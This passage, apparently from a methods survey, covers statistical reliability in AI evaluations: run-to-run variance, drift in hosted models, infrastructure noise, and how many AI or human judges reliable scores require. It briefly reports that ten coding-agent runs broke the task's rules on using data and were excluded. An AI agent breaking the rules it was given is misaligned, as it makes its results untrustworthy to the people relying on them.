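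Error bars based only on repeated runs leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, and Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for using them. Suppose two systems without any randomness answer 100 true-or-false questions, and A gets 50 right and B gets 52. Every repeated run would give the same scores, so the error bars would be zero, but A could easily score higher than B on another 100 questions.

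Averaging can also make trivial differences statistically significant. If system A has a 60% chance of being right on every true-or-false question and system B has 61%, enough repetitions will show that B is better. But a user who asked either system each question many times and took the majority answer would get nearly 100% of the questions right.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A company choosing a coding agent may care about one job of its own rather than a benchmark average. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied that situation in September 2026 in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked for a better one. They scored each delivered program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agent harnesses on each of two models, with 52 runs for each of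 the six pairings.

Excluding ten runs that broke the rules on using data, the median standard deviation of scores within a pairing of harness and model was 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. When two harnesses on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28 to 44% of possible draws. Scoring contributed little to this variation, since retraining a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

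The number of runs required depended on the comparison. Every run that kept to the rules improved on the original program, and the average gain was about 2.7 standard deviations, so it didn't take dozens of runs to show that the agents helped. Detecting the benefit of a larger model took about 21 runs per arm. Telling the harnesses apart took 39 to 113, because the gaps between them were only 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified needs only nine runs because it is larger, at 1.3 standard deviations.

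These repetitions took place over a few days, and the test flights came from 2006, the same year as the data the agents used for tuning. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then tested the programs on flights from 2007. The average gain over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and within a pairing, the 2006 and 2007 scores had a rank correlation of only 0.38. Much of the advantage of the better runs was therefore specific to 2006. All 312 runs used the same task, so even precise scores on it cannot establish which agent is better at machine-learning work in general.

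### What the intraclass correlation measures

Some researchers summarize run-to-run variation with the intraclass correlation, which for a single system is

variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between attempts at the same task)

The intraclass correlation equals 1 if the system always passes or always fails each task, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and reasoning, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests the retrieval of facts from several documents. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

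For AI systems, between about 25% and 70% of the variance in single results would not recur if the same questions were run again. As with the pupils tested in May and October, a single attempt per task would not show this.

Mustahsan and colleagues suggest trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves, but their own figures for the 26 questions at GAIA's hardest level are a reason to reject that advice.

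| System, with web search | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Implied run-to-run standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 6.0 points |

GPT-5 has twice the intraclass correlation of GPT-4o, but its overall score varies more from run to run. GPT-4o fails nearly every question, so its results can vary little between questions or between attempts. Because the object of measurement is the task, the coefficient describes how well the questions separate into ones the system can do and ones it cannot, not how well the benchmark separates systems.

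On FRAMES, 64 attempts reduced the run-to-run error in GPT-5's 77.3% accuracy to about half a point, but the error from having only 50 questions was still about four points. A more precise accuracy estimate would mainly require more questions. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts on GAIA's easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, but those counts apply to estimating the correlation, not accuracy.

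### Repeats that are only copies

Stored replies can make a judge look perfectly consistent. This happened at first in Anand's study, where 99.8% of the repeated judgments were copies. Anand had logged the identifier that comes with each reply and noticed that supposedly separate judgments had the same identifiers. An evaluator who saved only the scores could not have told a very consistent judge from a stored reply, so exact agreement across hundreds of repeats is a reason to check the logs before reporting it.

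Unlike storing replies, prompt caching reuses the server's earlier work on the input but still generates a new answer. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that it had a large effect on cost.

### Servers and compute allowances

A coding agent's score can depend on how much memory and processing power the evaluator gives it. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), agents scored six points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the most resources than with the least, which is more than the gap between many neighboring systems on leaderboards.

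Part of the six points comes from failures unrelated to ability. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's experiments, reports that allowances of up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Larger allowances helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. At that point the allowance is part of what the evaluation measures, so evaluators need to report it with the score. If all systems get the same allowance, any equal benefit cancels out of the comparison. Developers who test their own systems on their own machines may use different allowances, so the benefits may not cancel out.

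Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. Version 4.0 uses limits that do not affect the final scores, chosen after running the tasks with ample resources. Timeouts and errors were less frequent than in version 3.0.

The speed of a service can affect accuracy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the first and last weeks of its data on hosted open-weight models and found that several had become faster. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any query that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. Under such a rule, a faster server can raise a model's score even if the model is unchanged.

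For AI judges, the choice of provider seems to matter much less than the choice of model. Anand used the same judge through two providers, and the two routes differed in which systems they favoured only 1.4 to 5.0% as much as different current models did.

### The same name on a later date

Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect this, which is to request a single token from a service every hour and record the probabilities returned with it. In just over four months, the test flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 services. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. The test detects changes in probabilities, some of which may be too small to affect a benchmark score.

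Other studies have found that results change over time. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electronic property of materials. When the provider changed the service in November 2024, the typical prediction error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

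Requesting an exact model version helps but does not guarantee that the model will behave the same way on different dates. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August results from a supposedly fixed version. One component of the model's bias had halved while another was unchanged, so a single summary score could have hidden the change. The model had also become more likely to reason at length before answering. It did so on 59% of repeats in June, and on all repeats when the researchers tried to restore the June setup. They advise recording the date of each test along with the model's name.

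A difference between scores on two dates is evidence of drift only if it exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. They also asked the same versions the same questions twice, and the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Without this baseline, some of that variation would be mistaken for drift. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, a change must exceed 4.2 points to be detectable with one run on each date, or 1.3 points with ten. If the claim is only about change on the tasks tested, the choice of tasks adds no error.

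Tasks can change too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re point out that agent benchmarks rely on outside software that keeps changing after release. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The fixes therefore mattered mainly for absolute decisions and for comparisons with scores from the earlier version.

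Evaluators rarely repeat an evaluation on different dates. Anand's audit of papers that use AI judges to compare systems found that fewer than one in four stated whether they had repeated the evaluation in any way, and any repeats may have been on the same date. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically whether a fixed model version stays stable over time. Even the studies with the most repetitions cover short periods. Mustahsan and colleagues made all their attempts in October 2025, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made theirs between 13 and 17 September 2026.

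Most of the drift studies compare one model on two dates, which is too little to estimate the variance component for systems and occasions, σ²(so). With one model, an evaluator can't tell whether the model changed or the tasks became easier for all models. An evaluator would need to test several systems on several dates. Including an open-weight model, run on the evaluator's own hardware with frozen software, would help separate the two explanations. If that model's score moves by more than its usual run-to-run variation, the cause is probably in the tasks or the tools they depend on.

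## How many AI judges does an evaluation need?

Many tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining a concept, have no answer key, so evaluators often have another AI model score the answers. This makes the judge one more facet. The number of judges needed depends largely on σ²(sj), the extent to which judges favour different systems, because adding tasks or having the same judge score the answers again doesn't reduce it.

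### Ceilings on four task sets

Anand estimated σ²(sj) from about 350,000 judgments of systems' answers. Three of the four task sets were samples from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which consists of difficult requests. For the fourth, Anand kept only tasks on which five pilot systems had received very different scores. Nine judges scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5, using one general description of quality. Six were current models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic at each of three levels of capability. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a current judge reached through a second provider.

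The table gives the highest coefficient one judge could reach with unlimited tasks, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 if there are 30 tasks and each answer is scored three times.

| Task set | Tasks in the study | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges for 0.8, from the nine | Judges for 0.8, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 42 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
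| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected tasks | 30 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main result, reasoning that nobody would use the other three. That seems right for an evaluation that current models will score. The nine-judge figures are more relevant to anyone who wants a ranking to hold after today's judges are replaced, since published work typically used models like the outdated one.

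These judge counts are less certain than they look. With the six current judges, the 95% interval for MT-Bench's ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so one judge might reach 0.8 after all. The budget limited Arena-Hard to 17 tasks, and its nine-judge ceiling could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.86. Six judges from two companies also provide less information about judges in general than six unrelated ones would. A length limit cut off about 15% of the answers, which put wordy systems at a disadvantage with every judge and may have made the judges look more consistent than they are.

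Results also depend on what counts as a system. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between the 42 systems came from different prompts for the same model. If the aim is to compare models, the nine-judge ceiling drops from 0.600 to 0.404. Similar systems are also harder to separate. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of MT-Bench variance due to systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8%.

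### Twenty-five judges or five

The figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench depends as much on the number of tasks as on the judges. With all nine judges, the variance components are 0.044 for systems, 0.286 for system by task and 0.267 for the three-way interaction. The ceiling of 0.600 implies a system-by-judge component of about 0.029, because 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029) is 0.60. The coefficient for 30 tasks, one judge and one scoring is 0.463, which implies scoring noise of about 0.10.

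A coefficient of 0.8 requires an error variance of no more than a quarter of the system variance, or 0.011. With 30 tasks, the system-by-task interaction alone contributes 0.286/30, or 0.0095. That leaves only 0.0015 for everything that involves judges. Solving the error formula for the number of judges gives

nⱼ ≥ [σ²(sj) + σ²(stj)/nₜ + σ²(e)/(nₜnᵣ)] / [σ²(s)/4 − σ²(st)/nₜ]

where nᵣ is the number of times each judge scores an answer, here three.

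| Tasks | Judges for a coefficient of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 30 | 27 from these rounded components, 25 in Anand's calculation |
| 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 6 |
| 80 | 5 |
| 200 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 3 |

An evaluation using all 80 MT-Bench tasks would need about five judges and 1,200 judgments per system, compared with 25 judges and 2,250 judgments for 30 tasks. Anand's recommendation to add judges before tasks is good advice for someone with one judge and 80 tasks, but someone with several judges and 30 tasks would do better to add tasks first.

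With unlimited tasks, the minimum number of judges for a coefficient of 0.8 depends only on the ceiling c:

nⱼ ≥ 4(1 − c)/c

This gives three judges for MT-Bench's ceiling of 0.600, and six for the ceiling of 0.404 that applies to comparisons between models.

Having one judge score everything three times is a poor substitute for three judges. With 30 MT-Bench tasks and one judge scoring once, the minimum detectable difference is 0.63 points. Having that judge score everything three times reduces it to 0.61, whereas having three judges score everything once reduces it to 0.42.

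Evaluators who use one judge are unlikely to notice the problem. The usual way to calculate an error bar is to resample the tasks, which leaves out differences between judges. On these four task sets, Anand found that such error bars were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

### Changing how judges score

MT-Bench's own scoring method uses a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand compared it with the general 0-to-5 scale, using the same 38 systems, 33 tasks and eight judges. With MT-Bench's method, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the single-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. With 30 tasks, the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to three.

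Reference answers may explain much of this, since judges who all have the correct solution are less likely to disagree about which system got it right. But the scale and the instructions changed too, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

A required number of tasks means little when the target is near the ceiling. Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the estimated ceiling under MT-Bench's own method was 0.804, and one judge needed 860 tasks to reach 0.8. After matching, the estimate was 0.798, so no number of tasks was enough. A target of 0.75 gives a more stable comparison. One judge reaches it with 77 tasks, and two judges reach it with 30.

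Small details of a scoring guide can change a judge's scores. A judge that reads a list of descriptions for scores from 1 to 5 is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models tend to prefer scores at particular positions in the list. For most of the models they tested, averaging over a few random orders of the list was enough to reduce the error. When a judge scores several qualities at once, the order of the qualities also changes the results.

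### Comparing answers in pairs

Judges disagree much less about systems when they choose between two answers. Anand compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 tasks. Four judges picked the better answer, twice with the system's answer first and twice with it second. Eleven systems and 19 tasks had complete data. The variance component was 0.0801 for systems and 0.0011 for system by judge, so the single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, depending on the order of the answers.

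One likely reason is that judges use rating scales differently. Some give mostly middling marks, and some give the same answer a different mark on a second reading. In simulations, Messing found that these differences made ratings worse at ranking answers by their true quality but barely affected pairwise choices, because the same judge compares both answers at once.

One judge can have a ceiling of 0.986 and still be unable to separate similar systems. The 12 systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates against the opponent from 10% to 87%, so nearly any method would put them in roughly the right order. With one judge and 30 tasks, two win rates must differ by 19.1 points to exceed measurement error. Unlimited tasks would only lower that threshold to 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take at least four judges, if an estimate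 from only four judges and 11 systems is accurate.

Pairwise scoring also introduces position bias. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and reached 25 points for one system, so always putting the opponent second does not solve the problem. With so few tasks, some of that spread is probably chance. The usual remedy is to present every pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgments.

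The direction of position bias can change with the judges and the question, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. In a pilot by Messing, three judges comparing responses on political topics chose the second response about 81% of the time, and one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 92% of the time. Alternating the order and adjusting for position reduced the overall figure only to 66%.

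In the same study, using one judge instead of three raised the error variance by 101% with pairwise choices but by only 23% with ratings. This seems to conflict with Anand's result because the two studies measured different things. Messing estimated how often one kind of response wins overall, and the judges disagreed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first response in 5% to 15% of cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash picked it in 55% to 71%. Anand compared systems, and a judge's general leaning towards one position largely cancels out in that comparison because it affects all the systems in much the same way.

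Forcing a choice can also create an apparent difference between answers that the judge would score almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated two sets of answers separately on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points were not statistically significant. When the same judges had to pick a winner, they often picked a different one when asked again. Allowing ties or repeating the comparison would at least reveal this problem.

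### Safety ratings from three judges

Messing used safety ratings to study how accurately a panel of AI judges can estimate an overall rate. Four systems each received 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark and gave 141 responses in total, not counting three refusals. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge rated every response as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperature settings, which produced about 50,000 ratings. On average, 94% of the ratings were "safe".

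In an earlier version of the paper, Messing broke down the variance in single ratings. The interaction between response and judge accounted for the largest share, 44%, meaning that the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe. The latest version breaks down the variance in the overall average instead. The judges' average strictness accounts for the largest share of that variance, 43.8%, and the interaction between response and judge accounts for 16.7%.

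The two versions are consistent, despite the similar figures. Averaging over 141 responses and three judges divides the interaction component by 423 but the strictness component by only three. Working backwards shows that strictness accounts for less than 1% of the variance in a single rating, and that the judges' average safe rates have a standard deviation of only about two percentage points. This difference is easy to overlook in individual ratings, but it becomes the largest source of error in the average because extra responses don't reduce it.

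The earlier version left strictness out of the error bar, which was ±2.8 points around a safe rate of 94.2%. Including it widens the error bar to about ±3.7 points and changes the earlier advice, which was to add responses first. With the revised shares, doubling the number of judges to six would shrink the error bar by about 20%, compared with about 10% for doubling the number of responses.

The 44% also depends on the scale. When Messing expressed the ratings as log-odds, which stretch small differences near 100%, the interaction's share of the variance rose to 87%. Messing therefore warns against applying the exact percentages to benchmarks with different safe rates.

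Neither figure estimates σ²(sj), because the object of measurement is a response rather than a system. If one judge is unusually strict about every answer to a question on self-harm, that strictness adds to the response-by-judge interaction without favouring any system. In Anand's analysis, it is part of the task-by-judge interaction and cancels when all systems answer the same question.

More capable judges did not agree more. On 24 of the responses, Messing compared the original panel with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The interaction between response and judge made up 24% of the variance for the original panel and 61% for the newer one. Part of the increase occurred because other components shrank, which raises the interaction's share even if the judges disagree just as much. Still, the result does not support the idea that judges will stop disagreeing as models improve.

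### Essay scores and changes of judge

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), the largest study of judges' strictness, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each. The essays were for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 points below, a range of 219 points. Yet all the judges had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation ignores the average level of the marks, so a school that used it to choose a judge could not see the difference in strictness.

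The variance components for two essays on the same topic were 13,716 for real differences between essays, 4,048 for judges' strictness, 3,471 for the essay-by-judge interaction, 1,877 for repeated scoring, and 245 for judges being stricter on some topics than on others. With one judge and one scoring, these components give three quite different coefficients.

| What the score should hold for | Sources counted as error | Coefficient |
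|---|---|---|
| The same judge scoring again | Repeated scoring | 0.88 |
| The order of essays under another judge | Repeated scoring, essay by judge | 0.72 |
| The level of an essay under another judge | All four sources | 0.59 |

The first coefficient is already above 0.8 with one judge, so a developer who had only repeated the scoring might conclude that one judge was enough. Two judges are enough to bring the second coefficient to 0.8, and three are enough for the third.

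Replacing a judge with its successor can shift every mark. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its pupils' writing would appear to get much worse. The shifts have no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet line, so past updates don't help predict the next one. A simple precaution is to have both the old and new judges score a fixed set of essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and about 100 were enough to detect the smallest. All the judges ran on one company's servers, so changes in the service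 may have contributed to the shifts.

The same applies to a benchmark of AI systems. If an evaluator scores system A in March and system B in June, and the judge changes in between, the difference in their scores will partly reflect the change in the judge. Rescoring A's saved answers with the new judge removes the problem.

In the essay study by Song and colleagues, which compares students rather than essays, each student wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese. The seven AI raters agreed more on the emails, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for the stories. But the emails distinguished between students less reliably. With one task and one AI rater, the coefficient was 0.29 for emails and 0.39 for stories, because students who wrote one good email often wrote a weaker second one.

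The components also lead to different designs for stories and emails. For stories, the AI raters differed enough in which students they favoured that one rater can't exceed a reliability of 0.79, however many stories each student writes. Two raters could reach 0.8 with eight stories. For emails, one rater could reach 0.8 with 13 tasks and at most 0.94 with more. These counts are rough because they come from only 30 students and two tasks of each kind.

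Adding AI raters can lower reliability. On the email tasks, one human and two AI raters gave a lower reliability coefficient than one human and one AI rater. Song and colleagues attribute this to the weighting. In a plain average of three scores, the two AI raters have two thirds of the weight, so the more reliable human score counts for less. Giving human and AI raters half the weight each, however many there are of either, would avoid this.

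### Coefficients from a single judge

Some developers calculate a reliability coefficient from one judge's scores and report it as a property of the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested this practice on answers whose correct marks were known. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points the answer might contain, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points were present. It misjudged 4.7% of the points on the 180 answers with usable results.

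Zhu calculated KR-20, a traditional measure of how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's decisions and 0.523 for the correct ones. Since a perfect judge would have scored virtually the same, 0.522 doesn't show that this judge was mediocre. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

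The index of dependability for a pass mark has the same weakness. Zhu found values of 0.54 to 0.68 for a scorer that makes no mistakes, because the index counts the choice of checklist points as a source of error. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct marks, to show the value a perfect judge would get on the same answers.

The judge's mistakes were much more informative. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a company using it to screen answers would let too many through. Repeated scoring could not have revealed this without correct marks to compare against.

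### Judges that make the same mistakes

Generalizability theory treats whatever all the judges have in common as part of the universe score, so averaging over even 25 judges does not remove a shared preference for long answers. On the three public benchmarks, Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems.

Studies that check judges against known labels show that judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

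Kohli uses the average correlation r between the judges' mistakes to calculate an effective number of independent judges. The formula is the same as for groups of related tasks, and for k judges it gives k/[1 + (k − 1)r]. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the effective number is 2.2. The first five judges provide most of the benefit, with an effective number of 1.96. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/r, which is about 2.6.

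The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of questions, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. But an evaluator can identify the best judge only by checking the judges against correct labels. The average judge on the first set was right 67.5% of the time, so a panel is still better than a judge picked at random.

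Some of these mistakes are debatable. Kohli chose a third of the questions because people disagreed on them most, and a judge that sides with 45 of the 100 people counts as wrong. But the effective number of judges was also about 2.0 on a test of pairwise preferences, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten open-weight judges, whose effective number was 3.5.

Choosing judges from different companies helps only somewhat. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.2 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, so agreement among judges from the same family is weak evidence. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges an evaluation needed, and in Kohli's study, judges from seven families still made the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that neither family nor prompt style fully explained the shared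 errors.

These results do not contradict the D-study formula. When Anand averaged judges in groups of two and three, the system-by-judge variance of the averages was 0.93 to 1.11 times what the formula predicts. The formula predicts how fast differences between judges average out, but it does not cover shared mistakes, because they do not vary between judges.

A panel can therefore be very reliable and still rank things differently from people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), 17 small open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries. The panel's quality estimates had a reliability of 0.948, but their correlation with estimates from human ratings was only 0.37. Measurement error explains little of the gap, since the human estimates had a reliability of 0.859 and correcting for error in both sets of estimates raises the correlation only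 to about 0.41. The choice of judges and human raters explains more, as the rank correlation between the seven largest models and the three human experts was 0.69.

In Anand's analysis of the same summaries, adding judges and tasks improved reliability faster than accuracy. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement between the judges' ranking of systems and the experts', measured by Kendall's τ, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and had stopped improving by that point.

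The essay judges had a shared error too. Eleven of the 12 were stricter than the human markers, so the panel's average was about 88 points below the human marks. Sunkavalli reduced such errors by having each judge score some essays with known human marks, then shifting its other marks by the average difference. With ten such essays, the typical error fell from 191 to 167 points, and with 100 it fell to 160. The correction removes a judge's overall strictness but not its mistakes about particular essays. At a pass mark of 600, one corrected judge still misclassified 26% of essays.

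Disagreement between judges can help evaluators decide which answers people should check. In a test with 50 responses about state institutions, Messing found that the AI judges matched the human majority on every response in the third where the judges' ratings varied least, and on 55% of responses in the third where they varied most. But checking only the disputed answers would miss mistakes that all the judges make. In Kohli's study, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 29 of them, so a sample for human checking should include some answers that every judge agrees on.

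## How many human judges does an evaluation need?

AI judges can agree with one another and all be wrong, so evaluators often check them against people, usually called raters, or have raters score the responses instead. Raters also disagree, and they cost much more than AI judges. The number of raters an evaluation needs depends on whether it measures single responses, whole systems or the range of people's opinions.

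### Scoring a single response

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that government control of the media already affects what language models write. For that study, nine people judged which responses about state institutions were more favourable to a particular country. Messing reused their judgments of 50 responses to test AI judges. The nine people agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

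The Spearman–Brown formula for longer tests also predicts how much adding raters improves reliability. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability = kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.38 and k = 9, this gives 3.42/4.04, or 0.85, which is the combined reliability that Messing reports. To find how many raters a target ρ requires, an evaluator can rearrange the formula:

k = ρ(1 − r)/[r(1 − ρ)]

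For a target of 0.8, k is 6.5, so the evaluation needs seven raters per response.

| Raters per response | Reliability of their average | Correlation a perfect AI judge would have with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column, the square root of the reliability, is the correlation an AI judge would have with the human ratings if it gave every response exactly the score that an unlimited panel of people would give. With a single rater, that correlation is only 0.62 because individual raters disagree so much with one another. An evaluator who tested an AI judge against one rater might therefore reject it even if it were perfect.

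*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the equivalent formula from generalizability theory, with AI models as the object of measurement. It treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. By the 0.70 standard, four raters would be enough for the propaganda responses. Safety calibration, one of the qualities the paper measured, reached only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, leaving little difference between them to measure. The raters did not disagree about it unusually often, so harder test questions would probably help more than extra raters.

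The figure of seven ratings applies to the score of a single response. A comparison of systems, or an estimate of how often responses favour one country, may need fewer ratings per response. An evaluation could split 450 ratings into nine for each of 50 responses or one for each of 450 responses. By the formula for groups of related tasks, the overall percentage has about four times the error variance (1 + 8 × 0.38) with 50 responses as with 450. Using 450 responses would therefore halve the standard error, provided the raters have no general leaning towards one country, but no single response would have a dependable score.

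### More tasks or more ratings of each?

Two studies of how to spend a fixed number of ratings seem to give opposite advice.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied machine translation using 181 English documents. Fifteen systems had translated them into German and 13 systems into Chinese, counting one human translator in each language as a system. Three professional translators rated every version by marking each error as major or minor, and a formula turned these marks into scores. In total, the translators made nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments.

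The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They called a design stable if a second study with the same design usually preserved the direction of every significant difference found in the first. In both languages, rating each translation once was consistently more stable than rating half as many documents twice.

This is what generalizability theory predicts when the result is a system's average score. Suppose k raters score each system's answer to each of nₜ tasks, and the whole study uses nᵣ different raters. The error in comparing systems is then roughly

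σ²(st)/nₜ + σ²(sr)/nᵣ + σ²(str,e)/(nₜk)

where r stands for raters. A fixed budget fixes nₜk, the number of ratings per system, so the last term is the same however the evaluator divides the ratings. The middle term depends only on how many different people take part. That leaves the first term, which shrinks only with more tasks. If σ²(st) is 0.3 and σ²(str,e) is 0.5, one rating on each of 100 documents contributes 0.003 + 0.005 to the error, while two ratings on each of 50 documents contribute 0.006 + 0.005.

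The translators often disagreed about how the systems ranked on individual documents, but they agreed more about the ranking across all the documents they had both rated. For the Chinese systems, the average Kendall's τ between two translators' rankings was 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 across all their shared documents. The German figures were 0.40 and 0.69.

For German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations to raters at random. Under random assignment, a system can rank higher just because its translations went to lenient raters.

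In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) made a very different recommendation. They simulated ratings that resembled two real datasets, one of comments rated for toxicity and one of tweets rated for offensiveness. The real datasets had five ratings per item, too few to test larger panels directly. Model A responded to each item in the same way as the simulated people, and model B was a slightly distorted copy. The researchers tested how much data a statistical test needed to detect that A matched people better than B did.

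One of their measures was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the human mean. Even with 1,000 items, this measure required at least 25 raters per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could work better than more items with fewer ratings each. Another measure counted the items on which A came closer than B to the human mean, and there extra items helped more than extra ratings per item.

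| | Riley and colleagues | Homan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people rate | Errors in translations | How toxic or offensive a post is |
| Systems | 13 and 15 real ones | Two simulated ones, one a distorted copy of the other |
| Result for each system | Average score | Average distance from people's mean rating of each item |
| Better use of a fixed number of ratings | More documents, one rating each | Fewer items, many ratings each |

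Much of the conflict comes from the measure. Random error in single ratings does not push an average score up or down, so it cancels over many documents. But it always increases an absolute distance. Suppose people's ratings of a post, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25. Model A has the same true average as people, and model B is 0.05 too high. If ratings are normally distributed and each model gives as many responses as there are raters, the expected distances are:

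| Ratings per post | Model A's distance | Model B's distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0.024 |

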